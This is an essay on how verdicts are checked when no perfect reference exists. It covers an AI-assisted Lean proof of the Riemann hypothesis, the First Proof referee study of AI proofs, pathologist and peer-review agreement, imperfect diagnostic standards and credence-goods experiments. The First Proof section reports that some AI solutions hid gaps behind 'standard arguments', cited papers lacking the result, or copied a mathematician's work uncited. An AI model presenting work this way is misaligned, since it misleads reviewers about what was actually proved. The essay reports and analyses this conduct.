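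He thinks the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point. If the code had defined one of the 26 groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and there would be no proof to find. But if a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, the theorem would become easier to prove and a proof would be no reassurance, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines.

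### Whether a checked proof is enough

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize. The Institute's website still listed it as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk. The Institute does not accept direct submissions. It considers a solution only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and it has gained general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide.

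Under the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022), the Institute also decides whether a solution has gained this acceptance "in the sole discretion of CMI", and it does not have to explain its decision. Two different standards therefore apply to the same proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can check whether Alpöge's theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but only the Institute can decide whether it has earned the prize, which makes the second standard human-dependent.

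In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. On their view, the AI proofs so far don't qualify. It is sensible to want more than a kernel's check, but it would be clearer to call what they are asking for an explanation. Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true and still badly want to know why, and Lean is only meant to show that it is true.

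Alpöge did little to help with the second. His note mentioned more than 250,000 pages of material. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and said the true length was about 60,000 pages, much of it probably unnecessary.

Others have started to work out what the argument is. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts. The first, and by far the hardest, puts an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The second shows that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push those sums over the limit. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out misplaced zeros on the other side of 1/2. By November 22 Rubinstein had a 265-page draft in more familiar language, written with the help of three AI systems. It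 derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. The draft is already useful as an explanation, but nobody would accept the theorem if the draft were the only evidence for it.

A rival proof has no formal version, so specialists have to read it. Alessandro Maria Masullo has been writing it without AI, and the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced it within hours of Alpöge's release. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a 940-page manuscript that Masullo says is far from ready. Although the manuscript is a tiny fraction of the length of the Lean proof, nobody could certify it in a day.

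### First Proof and its referees

Most mathematicians still write their proofs in prose and rely on one another to check them. A project called First Proof has used the same method to test AI systems. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published, so no system can look up the answers.

The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. The organisers published ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week and then released the solutions. They didn't grade the submissions, and participants argued about them on a forum. OpenAI believed one of its proofs from this round was correct, but later withdrew it.

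Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a much stricter test in *First Proof Second Batch*. They again chose ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that another expert had reviewed. In April they also tried the problems on several leading AI models, giving them 30 minutes each, and the models solved none. The final set was therefore harder for AI than a random sample of research problems would have been.

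The organisers ran four systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Academic teams built the other three, which called publicly available models many times. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. One system produced no answer to one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions to grade.

Thirty specialists did the grading, most of it at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three referees. Using the referees' reports, they put each solution into one of four categories:

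- essentially flawless;
- needs minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- needs major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair;
- rejected, because the strategy can't clearly be saved.

The first two counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems, though this doesn't mean that any one system solved all seven. On two more, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made much progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. One solution, to a problem about random processes, took a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees.

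Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the weaker solutions tended to give the routine parts in meticulous detail but pass quickly over the hardest step, sometimes with only an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of a paper that didn't contain the result. If one step of a forty-step proof is unsupported, a reader who spot-checks ten steps at random will miss it 75% of the time. A specialist does better because they know which step is likely to be hard and can go straight to it.

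A kernel doesn't need this skill, because it checks every step and doesn't accept "standard arguments". It can also catch small slips. OpenAI had to retract three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three came with Lean code. A sign error in a formal proof would normally stop it from compiling, but a sign error in the theorem's statement might go unnoticed.

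But the referees could judge things that Lean does not check. Several solutions to one problem followed, almost line by line, an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set it. They used his labels and invented terms but did not cite the paper. The organisers remark that a human author would have faced a charge of plagiarism. The referees also reported on whether a proof contained new ideas and was well written, though the organisers asked them to give most weight to correctness.

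Even correctness was partly a matter of degree. The organisers let referees ask one another mathematical questions only for clarification, and told them to reach their own judgements. Some referees asked the editors where the lines between categories fell. The line between minor and major revisions mattered most, because it separated a pass from a fail. Two referees could find the same gap in a proof but grade the proof differently because one thought the gap would take an afternoon to fix and the other thought a month.

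## Studies in which expert judgement is the reference standard

The First Proof referees might disagree about how serious a gap was, but they could all point to the missing step. Pathologists who examine breast tissue under a microscope have less concrete evidence, because the cells vary continuously from normal to cancerous and pathologists divide this range into categories. No instrument identifies the right category, so researchers usually judge pathologists' accuracy by comparing them with other pathologists.

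### 6,900 readings of 240 biopsies

*Variability in Pathologists' Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides* (Elmore, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) uses data from the Breast Pathology (B-Path) study, which included one slide from each of 240 biopsies. Three internationally recognized pathologists read all the slides separately and gave the same diagnosis on 180 of them (75%). They discussed the other 60 at day-long meetings until they had a consensus diagnosis for every slide. Their first readings matched the consensus 90.3% of the time, but this figure slightly overstates their accuracy because each of them helped form the consensus.

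Between 2011 and 2014, 115 practising pathologists from eight US states each read 60 of the slides without knowing what the panel had decided. That made 6,900 readings, of which 5,194, or 75.3%, matched the consensus. The rate depended heavily on the diagnosis:

| Panel's consensus | Slides | Pathologists who agreed | Gave a more serious diagnosis | Gave a less serious diagnosis | Panel members' own first readings that agreed |
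|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | n/a | 4% | 97% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) | 73 | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 13% | n/a | 91% |

In DCIS, the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Atypia means that some cells look abnormal but are not cancer, though they raise the risk of cancer later.

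Pathologists rarely disagreed with the panel about invasive cancer, but they disagreed with it about atypia more often than not. The researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' did, so we can't assume these disagreements were errors. The researchers also gave the 115 participants no definitions of the categories, so some may have been competently applying a different standard.

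The researchers tested whether the result depended on the panel's more debatable choices. In 17 cases, the panel initially disagreed and its eventual consensus differed from the participants' most common diagnosis. Using the participants' diagnosis as the reference in those cases barely changed the results. This is reassuring about the 75.3% figure, but the test only replaced the panel's opinion with the participants'.

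Discussion sometimes helped the panel find something that was clearly present. On one slide, two of the three experts had missed a tiny area of invasive cancer, which the panel confirmed when it met. A majority vote on their first readings would have missed the cancer.

B-Path deliberately included many difficult slides. Atypia made up 30% of its cases, compared with 4–10% of biopsies in ordinary practice. Elmore and colleagues therefore estimated what the results would mean for an American woman in her fifties. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, the panel would confirm 92.3% of all diagnoses, including 97.7% of those of invasive cancer. But it would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, choosing something less serious for 53.6% and something more serious for 8.6%. A woman diagnosed with atypia therefore has good reason to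 ask for a second opinion, despite the high overall rate of agreement.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

Two judges can agree about most cases and still agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two doctors examine the same 100 patients and each diagnoses a rare disease in 5 of them, but no patient is diagnosed by both. The doctors agree about the 90 patients whom neither diagnosed, so their agreement is 90%. If each had picked five patients at random, they would have agreed about 90.5% of the patients on average.

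*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It measures how far the judges got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The two doctors score (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

An experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, provides a real example. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, each of which decided whether to accept them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

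| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers (22 accepted and 101 rejected), or 74.1%. If each had accepted the same number of papers but chosen them at random, they would be expected to both accept 43 × 44/166, or about 11.4 papers, and both reject 123 × 122/166, or about 90.4. That is 61.3% of the papers, so kappa is (0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613), or 0.33. Their agreement was only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

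The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.34, so the conference's growth had not made its decisions noticeably less consistent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees agreed even less on which papers to select for special presentations. One picked 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

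Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the judges, so comparing it between studies is risky. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, cites kappa values from 0.23 to 0.78 for different aspects of DCIS grading and warns that they are not directly comparable. Kappa also can't show which judge is right or why judges disagree.

### Why the committees disagreed

Cortes and Lawrence tried to find out why by splitting each reviewer's score into the quality that all the reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of these three parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Generosity is easy to correct, because the records will show if a reviewer gives every paper an extra point. Once they had removed it, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers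 didn't share.

In 2021 the organisers showed the people who had overseen the reviews what the other committee had written and asked them about the disputed papers. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was borderline. In 45% the respondent stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right.

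Some of the disagreements were about things that anyone with the right knowledge could check. For example, one committee had noticed an incorrect proof, or an earlier paper with much the same result, that the other had missed. More careful reviewing would help in those cases, but not where two careful reviewers disagree about whether an idea is interesting.

The two committees also reached unanimous but opposite decisions on 24 papers. An author who saw only one committee's reviews would have had good reason to think the decision was reliable.

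Duplicating reviews takes a lot of work, so conferences seldom do it. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ordinary review records from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate two committees and estimate the noise in reviewing. With three reviewers on each committee, the simulated disagreement for 2021 was close to the 23.0% in the NeurIPS experiment. If such estimates are reliable, an outsider could learn how noisy a conference's reviewing is without an experiment.

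Even perfect agreement would not show that the decisions were good. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree on everything by accepting the papers with the most references. For evidence from outside the committees, they checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers after seven years. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a correlation of 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

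They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. This may be slightly too harsh. Accepted papers nearly all had high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the quantities barely varies. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, since a sound paper on an unfashionable subject may get few of them, though they have the advantage of coming from people who weren't defending their own 2014 decisions.

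### When the same judge scores the same thing twice

A NeurIPS reviewer scores each paper once, so the scores don't show whether an opinion is settled or a passing mood. To measure how consistent a judge is, researchers have to give them the same item again without telling them it is a repeat.

From 2005 to 2008, Robert Hodgson tested the consistency of 65 to 70 expert judges a year at a major American wine competition (*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, 2008). Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, much as the NeurIPS reviewers were better at judging weak papers.

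Competitions also disagree with one another. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) looked at 2,440 wines that had each entered more than three competitions. Of these, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of the gold medallists also won no award at some other competition. Winning gold at one competition did not make a wine any more likely to win gold at another. This is stronger evidence of disagreement than the 84% figure, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances to win nothing.

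A judge's inconsistency is easy to confuse with disagreement between judges, because it causes some of that disagreement. Suppose each judge has a usual yes-or-no verdict on every item but gives the opposite verdict at random 10% of the time. A judge who sees an item twice will give the same verdict 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two judges with identical standards will also agree 82% of the time. If two judges who lapse this often agree only 75% of the time, their usual verdicts must differ on about 11% of the items. Most of their disagreement then comes from lapses, and the rest comes from different standards.

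Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had pathologists read the same 60 breast slides twice, at least nine months apart. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a study of a new way to image tissue, reports that these pathologists agreed with themselves 92% of the time on invasive cancer, 84% on DCIS and 53% on atypia. These rates are close to those at which the B-Path participants agreed with the panel. Agreement with oneself and agreement with a panel are different measures, but the similar rates suggest that much of the disagreement over atypia would remain even if everyone accepted the panel's standard.

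How to handle inconsistent judgements depends on their cause. If a judge gives different readings of the same case, averaging several of them gives a better idea of what that judge usually thinks. If two judges apply different standards, averaging produces a compromise that neither of them holds, and it would be better to settle what the category means.

A narrower question can also make verdicts steadier. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course that taught 751 pathologists to score lung tumours for a protein called PD-L1. They scored each of 15 samples on two days. When asked whether a tumour was above or below a 1% cutoff, they repeated their verdict 95.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. At a 50% cutoff, the figures were 91.4% and 0.83. Some of them may have remembered their earlier answers, which is much less likely after nine months. These figures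 also don't measure accuracy, since a pathologist can give the same wrong verdict twice.

### A perfect test that looks mediocre

An imperfect reference standard also distorts the results for anything measured against it. Medical researchers usually report a test's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease who test negative.

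Suppose a company invents a perfect test for a disease that 20% of people have, but nobody knows the test is perfect. Researchers try it on 1,000 people and compare its results with those of the best existing method, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

- Of the 200 people who have the disease, the reference flags 180 and misses 20.
- Of the 800 who don't, it clears 720 and wrongly flags 80.
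- The reference therefore flags 260 people and clears 740.

The perfect test flags only 180 of the 260 people the experts called diseased, because the other 80 are healthy. It clears 720 of the 740 they called healthy. The researchers count every error in the reference as an error in the new test, so they conclude that its sensitivity is 180/260, or 69%, and its specificity is 720/740, or 97%.

The general formulas appear in Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. Let p be the share of people with the disease, Se and Sp the true sensitivity and specificity of the new test, and Se′ and Sp′ those of the reference. If the two make their errors independently, then

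apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)] / [p·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp′)]

apparent specificity = [p(1 − Se)(1 − Se′) + (1 − p)·Sp·Sp′] / [p(1 − Se′) + (1 − p)·Sp′]

The denominator of the first formula is the share of people whom the reference flags. The numerator is the share whom both flag, which includes ill people flagged correctly and healthy people flagged by mistake. The second formula does the same for the people whom the reference clears.

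The distortion depends on how common the disease is, so two hospitals could reach opposite conclusions about the same perfect test. If half of the people had the disease, the test would appear 90% sensitive. If only 5% did, most of the people the reference flagged would be healthy, and the test would appear 32% sensitive.

Subtil and colleagues show that when the errors are independent, an imperfect reference can only make a useful test look worse than it is, or at best leave its score unchanged. Shared errors can have the opposite effect. Imagine a rival product that simply copies the reference, mistakes included. It flags all of the 260 and clears all of the 740, so it scores 100% on both measures:

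| New test | True sensitivity and specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 69% | 97% |
| As good as the reference, with independent errors | 90%, 90% | 65% | 88% |
| A copy of the reference | 90%, 90% | 100% | 100% |

A hospital that went by these scores would buy the copy and reject the perfect test.

Real products that learn from experts' diagnoses can come close to copying the experts, including their mistakes. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of evidence on mild prostate abnormalities, describes a study in which 13 pathologists and two trainees graded 100 prostate biopsies. Researchers compared the grades with a consensus of three experts, using a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The readers' median score was 0.82, and a deep-learning system scored 0.85. This is good evidence that the software can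 predict the panel's grades, but it doesn't show that the software is better at finding dangerous cancers. If the software were better than the panel, its correct disagreements with the panel would lower its score.

### Correcting for known errors

Researchers who know how often the reference errs can try to correct for its errors. Staquet and colleagues devised a correction that works for the perfect test above. The reference flags 10% of healthy people and 90% of ill ones, so it would flag 100 of the 1,000 people if none were ill. Each ill person adds 0.8 to that number on average. A total of 260 is 160 more than 100, which implies that 160/0.8, or 200, people are ill.

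The researchers then repeat the calculation for the 200 people whom the new test flagged. The reference flagged 180 of them. If all 200 were healthy, it would have flagged only 20, and the extra 160 implies that all 200 are ill. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 200/200, or 100%.

The correction assumes that the two tests err independently, and it gives impossible results for the copy. The copy flagged 260 people, all of whom the reference also flagged. The same arithmetic puts the number of ill people among those 260 at 292.5 and the sensitivity at 146%.

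Researchers can tell that something is wrong when they get an impossible answer, but not necessarily when the errors overlap less. Suppose a new test is truly 90% sensitive and 90% specific. If its errors were independent of the reference's, the test and the reference would both flag 170 of the same people. If they shared just enough errors to raise that number to 180, the corrected sensitivity would be 96%, which is wrong but believable.

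Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested the method on simulated data. The method was accurate when errors were independent, though it could give impossible answers if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of people had the disease. It did poorly when the tests shared errors.

In a real example, doctors compared a cell test with biopsies in 261 HIV patients. The cell test appeared 65% sensitive. An earlier study had put the biopsy's sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%, and correcting for the biopsy's errors with those figures raised the estimate of the cell test's sensitivity to 89%. If the biopsy's specificity had been 95%, the corrected estimate would have been about 75%. Anyone who relies on the corrected result is therefore relying on the earlier study, and on its patients having been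 similar to these.

### Combining several imperfect references

When nobody knows the reference's error rates, researchers often use more than one reference. A *composite standard* combines them by a fixed rule. With two references, an "and" rule counts a person as ill only if both are positive, while an "or" rule requires only one positive result.

Suppose two references are each 90% sensitive and specific, with independent errors, and 20% of patients have the disease. Under the "and" rule, which counts patients as diseased only if both references do, a perfect test appears 95% sensitive and 95% specific. Against a single reference, it appears 69% sensitive and 97% specific, so the rule greatly improves apparent sensitivity but slightly lowers apparent specificity. Under the "or" rule, which requires only one positive reference, apparent sensitivity drops to 57% because two references together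 wrongly flag more healthy people than one does. Researchers therefore have to know which kind of error matters more before they choose a rule. If the second reference repeats the first one's mistakes, neither rule improves on a single reference.

In *discrepant analysis*, researchers use the second reference only where the new test and the first reference disagree. This may take less work, but the new test's results then affect the standard used to judge it. A test that copies the first reference would never disagree with it, so researchers would never check the copy against the second reference, and it would keep its perfect score. Subtil and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration considers the method inappropriate. They found some conditions in which it came closer to the truth than the alternatives, but researchers would have to know that those conditions held.

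An expert panel like B-Path's is another way to combine judgements. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right 97% of the time. But if they all learned the same mistaken rule, the majority will be wrong whenever the rule is. Discussion can reveal overlooked evidence, as it did with the tiny area of invasive cancer, but it also lets a confident expert talk the others out of a correct answer. Agreement reached after discussion is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement before it.

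### Estimating accuracy with no reference at all

*Latent class models* treat the true diagnosis as unknown and estimate it together with the accuracy of every test. Counting the unknowns helps show how this is possible.

Two tests for a disease involve five unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the prevalence of the disease. The data consist of four counts: the people flagged by both tests, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither. Once the researchers know the total, only three of these counts can vary freely, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

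Hui and Walter found a way around this in 1980. They gave both tests to two groups of people with different rates of disease. The second group adds three more figures but only one more unknown, its own prevalence, provided that each test is equally accurate in both groups. A third test given to a single group also makes the numbers match:

| Design | Unknowns | Free figures in the data |
|---|---|---|
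| Two tests, one group | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two groups | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one group | 7 | 7 |

The extra information comes from how often the tests agree. Suppose that three tests each flag 26% of people. If the tests were unrelated, any two would both flag about 7% of people. If they both flag 17% instead, something must be causing the excess. The model assumes that the disease is the only cause. Fitting the model to the pattern of agreement can then give estimates that 20% of people are ill and that each test is 90% sensitive and specific.

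This is correct if the errors are independent. But if the three tests are copies of one another, they agree about everyone, and fitting the model will give the result that 26% of people are ill and all three tests are perfect. The model will also fit the data exactly, so a researcher couldn't detect the mistake from the data.

The requirement that tests be equally accurate in both groups can fail too. If one group comes from a hospital and the other from routine screening, the hospital patients may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

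With seven unknowns and seven figures, researchers have no data left over to test the assumptions. Adding more tests would provide spare data, and newer models allow for shared errors. But Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, report that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data well and still give different estimates of accuracy. Researchers then have to choose between the models on other grounds.

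### Has the trust gone anywhere?

Each of these methods replaces trust in the reference with trust in an assumption about the reference's error rates, which errors matter, or whether the tests' errors are independent. None of the methods produces an independent test from the verdicts alone.

This can still be progress, because some assumptions are easier to check than a verdict. A blood test and a scan work so differently that they are unlikely to make the same mistakes, and someone with no diagnostic training can understand why. Researchers can measure a reference's error rates by giving some patients a better test that is too expensive or invasive to give everyone. It is much harder to believe that three pathologists who studied the same textbooks and are looking at the same slide make independent mistakes, so a latent class model of their verdicts would mostly measure how well they have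 learned to agree.

Later patient outcomes come closer to an independent test, because whether a woman develops invasive cancer over the next ten years doesn't depend on what a panel thought of her slide. Researchers could take stored slides from women whose later health they know, and identify the women whose slides the panel calls atypia but other pathologists call benign. If these women developed cancer about as often as women whose slides everyone called benign, the panel's diagnosis would have added nothing useful. If they developed it about as often as women with undisputed atypia, the panel would have seen something the others missed.

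Such a study would need many more slides than B-Path, which had only 72 with atypia. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% risk and a 10% risk, researchers would need about 430 women in each group. They would also have to compare women who had received similar treatment, because surgery after a DCIS diagnosis may prevent the cancer that would have shown the diagnosis was right.

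A good outcome also doesn't always show whether a slide was read correctly. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 experts from the United Kingdom and Ireland reviewed ten biopsies that local pathologists couldn't agree on. In all ten cases, doctors had later removed more tissue and found no cancer or remaining atypia, and the woman's next annual mammogram was normal. These results don't show whether the original slides contained atypia, since the first biopsy might have removed it all and most women with atypia would be healthy a year later anyway.

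For a patient, though, the diagnosis matters mainly because of the cancer risk it indicates. If enough slides came from patients whose outcomes were known, doctors could draw the line between benign tissue and atypia where it best predicts cancer. They could then test both the panel and other pathologists against that line.

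## Experiments on buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Researchers can follow hundreds of women to learn which diagnoses predicted cancer, but each woman sees only what happened to her. Goldman's car owner has a milder version of the same problem, being able to tell that the engine starts but not whether all the work was necessary.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Clothes are a *search good* because shoppers can inspect them before paying, while wine is an *experience good* because shoppers have to drink it to find out whether they like it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the *credence good*, whose quality a buyer can't fully judge even after using it. Examples include repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city.

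*How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* describes two pieces of information a buyer may lack. Patients often don't know which treatment they need. They may also be unable to tell which treatment they received, such as whether an infusion contained a cheap drug or an expensive one.

A dishonest seller can exploit this ignorance in three ways. *Overtreatment* means doing more than the problem requires. *Undertreatment* means doing too little to solve it. *Overcharging* means billing for more work than the seller did.

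*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses simple payoffs to show how the three differ. Suppose a working car is worth 10 to its owner. A minor repair costs the garage 2 and fixes only minor faults, while a major repair costs 6 and fixes any fault. The garage charges 6 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one.

| Fault | What the garage does | Owner's gain | Garage's gain | Total |
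|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor repair, charges 6 (honest) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Minor | Minor repair, charges 8 (overcharging) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Minor | Major repair, charges 8 (overtreatment) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Major | Major repair, charges 8 (honest) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Major | Minor repair, charges 8 (undertreatment and overcharging) | −8 | 6 | −2 |

In three of these cases the owner ends up with a working car and a bill for 8. From that alone, the owner can't tell whether the fault was major, the garage did needless work, or it billed for work it never did. Undertreatment is easier to notice because the car still doesn't run. It also does the most harm, while overcharging just moves money from the owner to the garage.

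### A market in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students trade under these payoffs for real money. Each group had four buyers and four sellers and played 16 rounds. In each round the sellers set their two prices, and the buyers decided whether to buy before anyone had diagnosed the problem, which was equally likely to be minor or major. The seller then learned which it was and chose which repair to make and which of the two prices to charge. Anyone who didn't trade in a round received 1.6.

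The researchers switched four features on or off, which made 16 versions of the market:

- *liability*: the seller has to solve the buyer's problem;
- *verifiability*: the seller has to charge the price of the repair actually provided;
- *reputation*: buyers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before;
- *competition*: buyers see the prices of all four sellers and choose among them.

Standard economic theory assumes that everyone is rational and selfish. If none of the four features is present, a selfish seller always does the minor repair and charges the major price. This solves the buyer's problem half the time, which is worth 5 on average, so buying beats the guaranteed 1.6 only if the price is 3 or less (prices were whole numbers). But at a price of 3 the seller earns 1, which is also less than 1.6, so the theory predicts no trade.

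Either liability or verifiability should fix this. With liability, sellers still charge the major price every time, but every repair works, so buyers should accept a price of up to 8. With verifiability, a seller can reassure buyers by setting prices that give the same profit on both repairs. At prices of 6 and 10, either repair earns the seller 4, so the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one.

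The table gives each market's efficiency, meaning the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers together obtained:

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

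Liability made by far the largest difference. Verifiability had no effect in the basic market and seems to have helped somewhat when sellers competed, but even then buyers and sellers obtained less than half of the possible gains.

Competition lowered the average price from 7.08 to 5.35 in the markets without rules and raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 73%. But sellers undertreated 73% of the buyers with major problems, so the extra trade did not make the market more efficient. Reputation also brought in more buyers and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same. In the markets without liability or competition, buyers earned less on average than the 1.6 they would have received for not trading.

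Sellers behaved more honestly than theory predicted. In the basic market without rules, 27% of them provided the right repair in all 16 rounds. But honest sellers could not prove that they were honest, and buyers who had just been undertreated bought in the next round only 32% of the time, compared with 57% after a successful repair.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version online with about 300 buyers and 300 sellers. Efficiency, measured differently here, was 61% without rules, 65% with verifiability and 84% with liability. The difference between 61% and 65% was not statistically significant. Sellers were more honest than the students had been, but liability was again the rule that helped.

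### Seeing the repair but not the need

In these experiments, "verifiability" means that the buyer can see which repair the seller provided. Buyers also needed to check whether it was the right repair, but they had no way to do so. For example, a garage that hands back the old brake pads proves that it replaced them, but not that they were worn out.

Buyers could in principle have used the prices to avoid any seller who earned more from one repair than from the other. This would have required sellers to set prices that earned them the same profit on both repairs, and they hardly ever did. With verifiability alone, about 95% of price pairs made the minor repair more profitable, including the most common pair, 6 and 8.

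Equal profits did not guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, a seller earns 2 from either. A buyer with a minor problem gains 6 from the minor repair but 2 from the major one. Sellers who charged these prices gave 38% of such buyers the major repair, which left the sellers' profit unchanged and reduced the buyer's gain to the same amount. Dulleck and colleagues think these sellers disliked earning less than their customers.

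In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggested asking mechanics to put replaced parts in the boot of the car. After the experiment, they and Sutter wrote that this can't be an effective remedy. It is still a reasonable precaution against being billed for parts the garage never replaced.

### Audits with a planted answer

Outside the laboratory, a buyer can't easily tell how often sellers cheat, because that requires knowing what the buyer needed. Economists have got around this by creating a problem themselves and sending someone to take it to a seller while posing as a customer. They know the right answer before the seller gives a verdict, as LIGO's team did when it secretly injected a signal.

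In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter studied computer repairs this way. Undercover customers took computers with the same defective memory module to 61 Austrian shops and followed the same script, except that half said they had insurance, according to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016). Repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Some shops may have overcharged because they misdiagnosed the fault, but that doesn't explain why insured customers were charged more, since insurance doesn't make a memory module harder to diagnose.

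Taxi rides leave even less room for honest mistakes. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent passengers in groups of three from the same taxi stand in Athens to the same destination, a minute or two apart. One passenger gave the destination in Greek. Another did the same but added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English, which suggested that he didn't know the fare system either. Each carried a hidden satellite logger that recorded the route and speed.

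The logger let the researchers distinguish overtreatment from overcharging. In 2010 a daytime ride cost €1.16 plus €0.66 per kilometre, excluding charges for slow traffic, so a direct 12-kilometre ride should have cost €9.08. A driver who overtreated the passenger by taking an 18-kilometre route would collect €13.04, the correct fare for that distance. A driver who took the direct route but overcharged by applying the night rate of €1.16 per kilometre would collect €15.08.

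The completed study covered 348 rides on 16 routes. Loukas Balafoutas reports that drivers took passengers who didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those for locals. They overcharged about 20% of foreigners and about 5% of other passengers. Most drivers were honest. An early analysis of 174 rides had also suggested that drivers cheated well-dressed passengers more, but Balafoutas and colleagues found no clear effect of income in the full sample.

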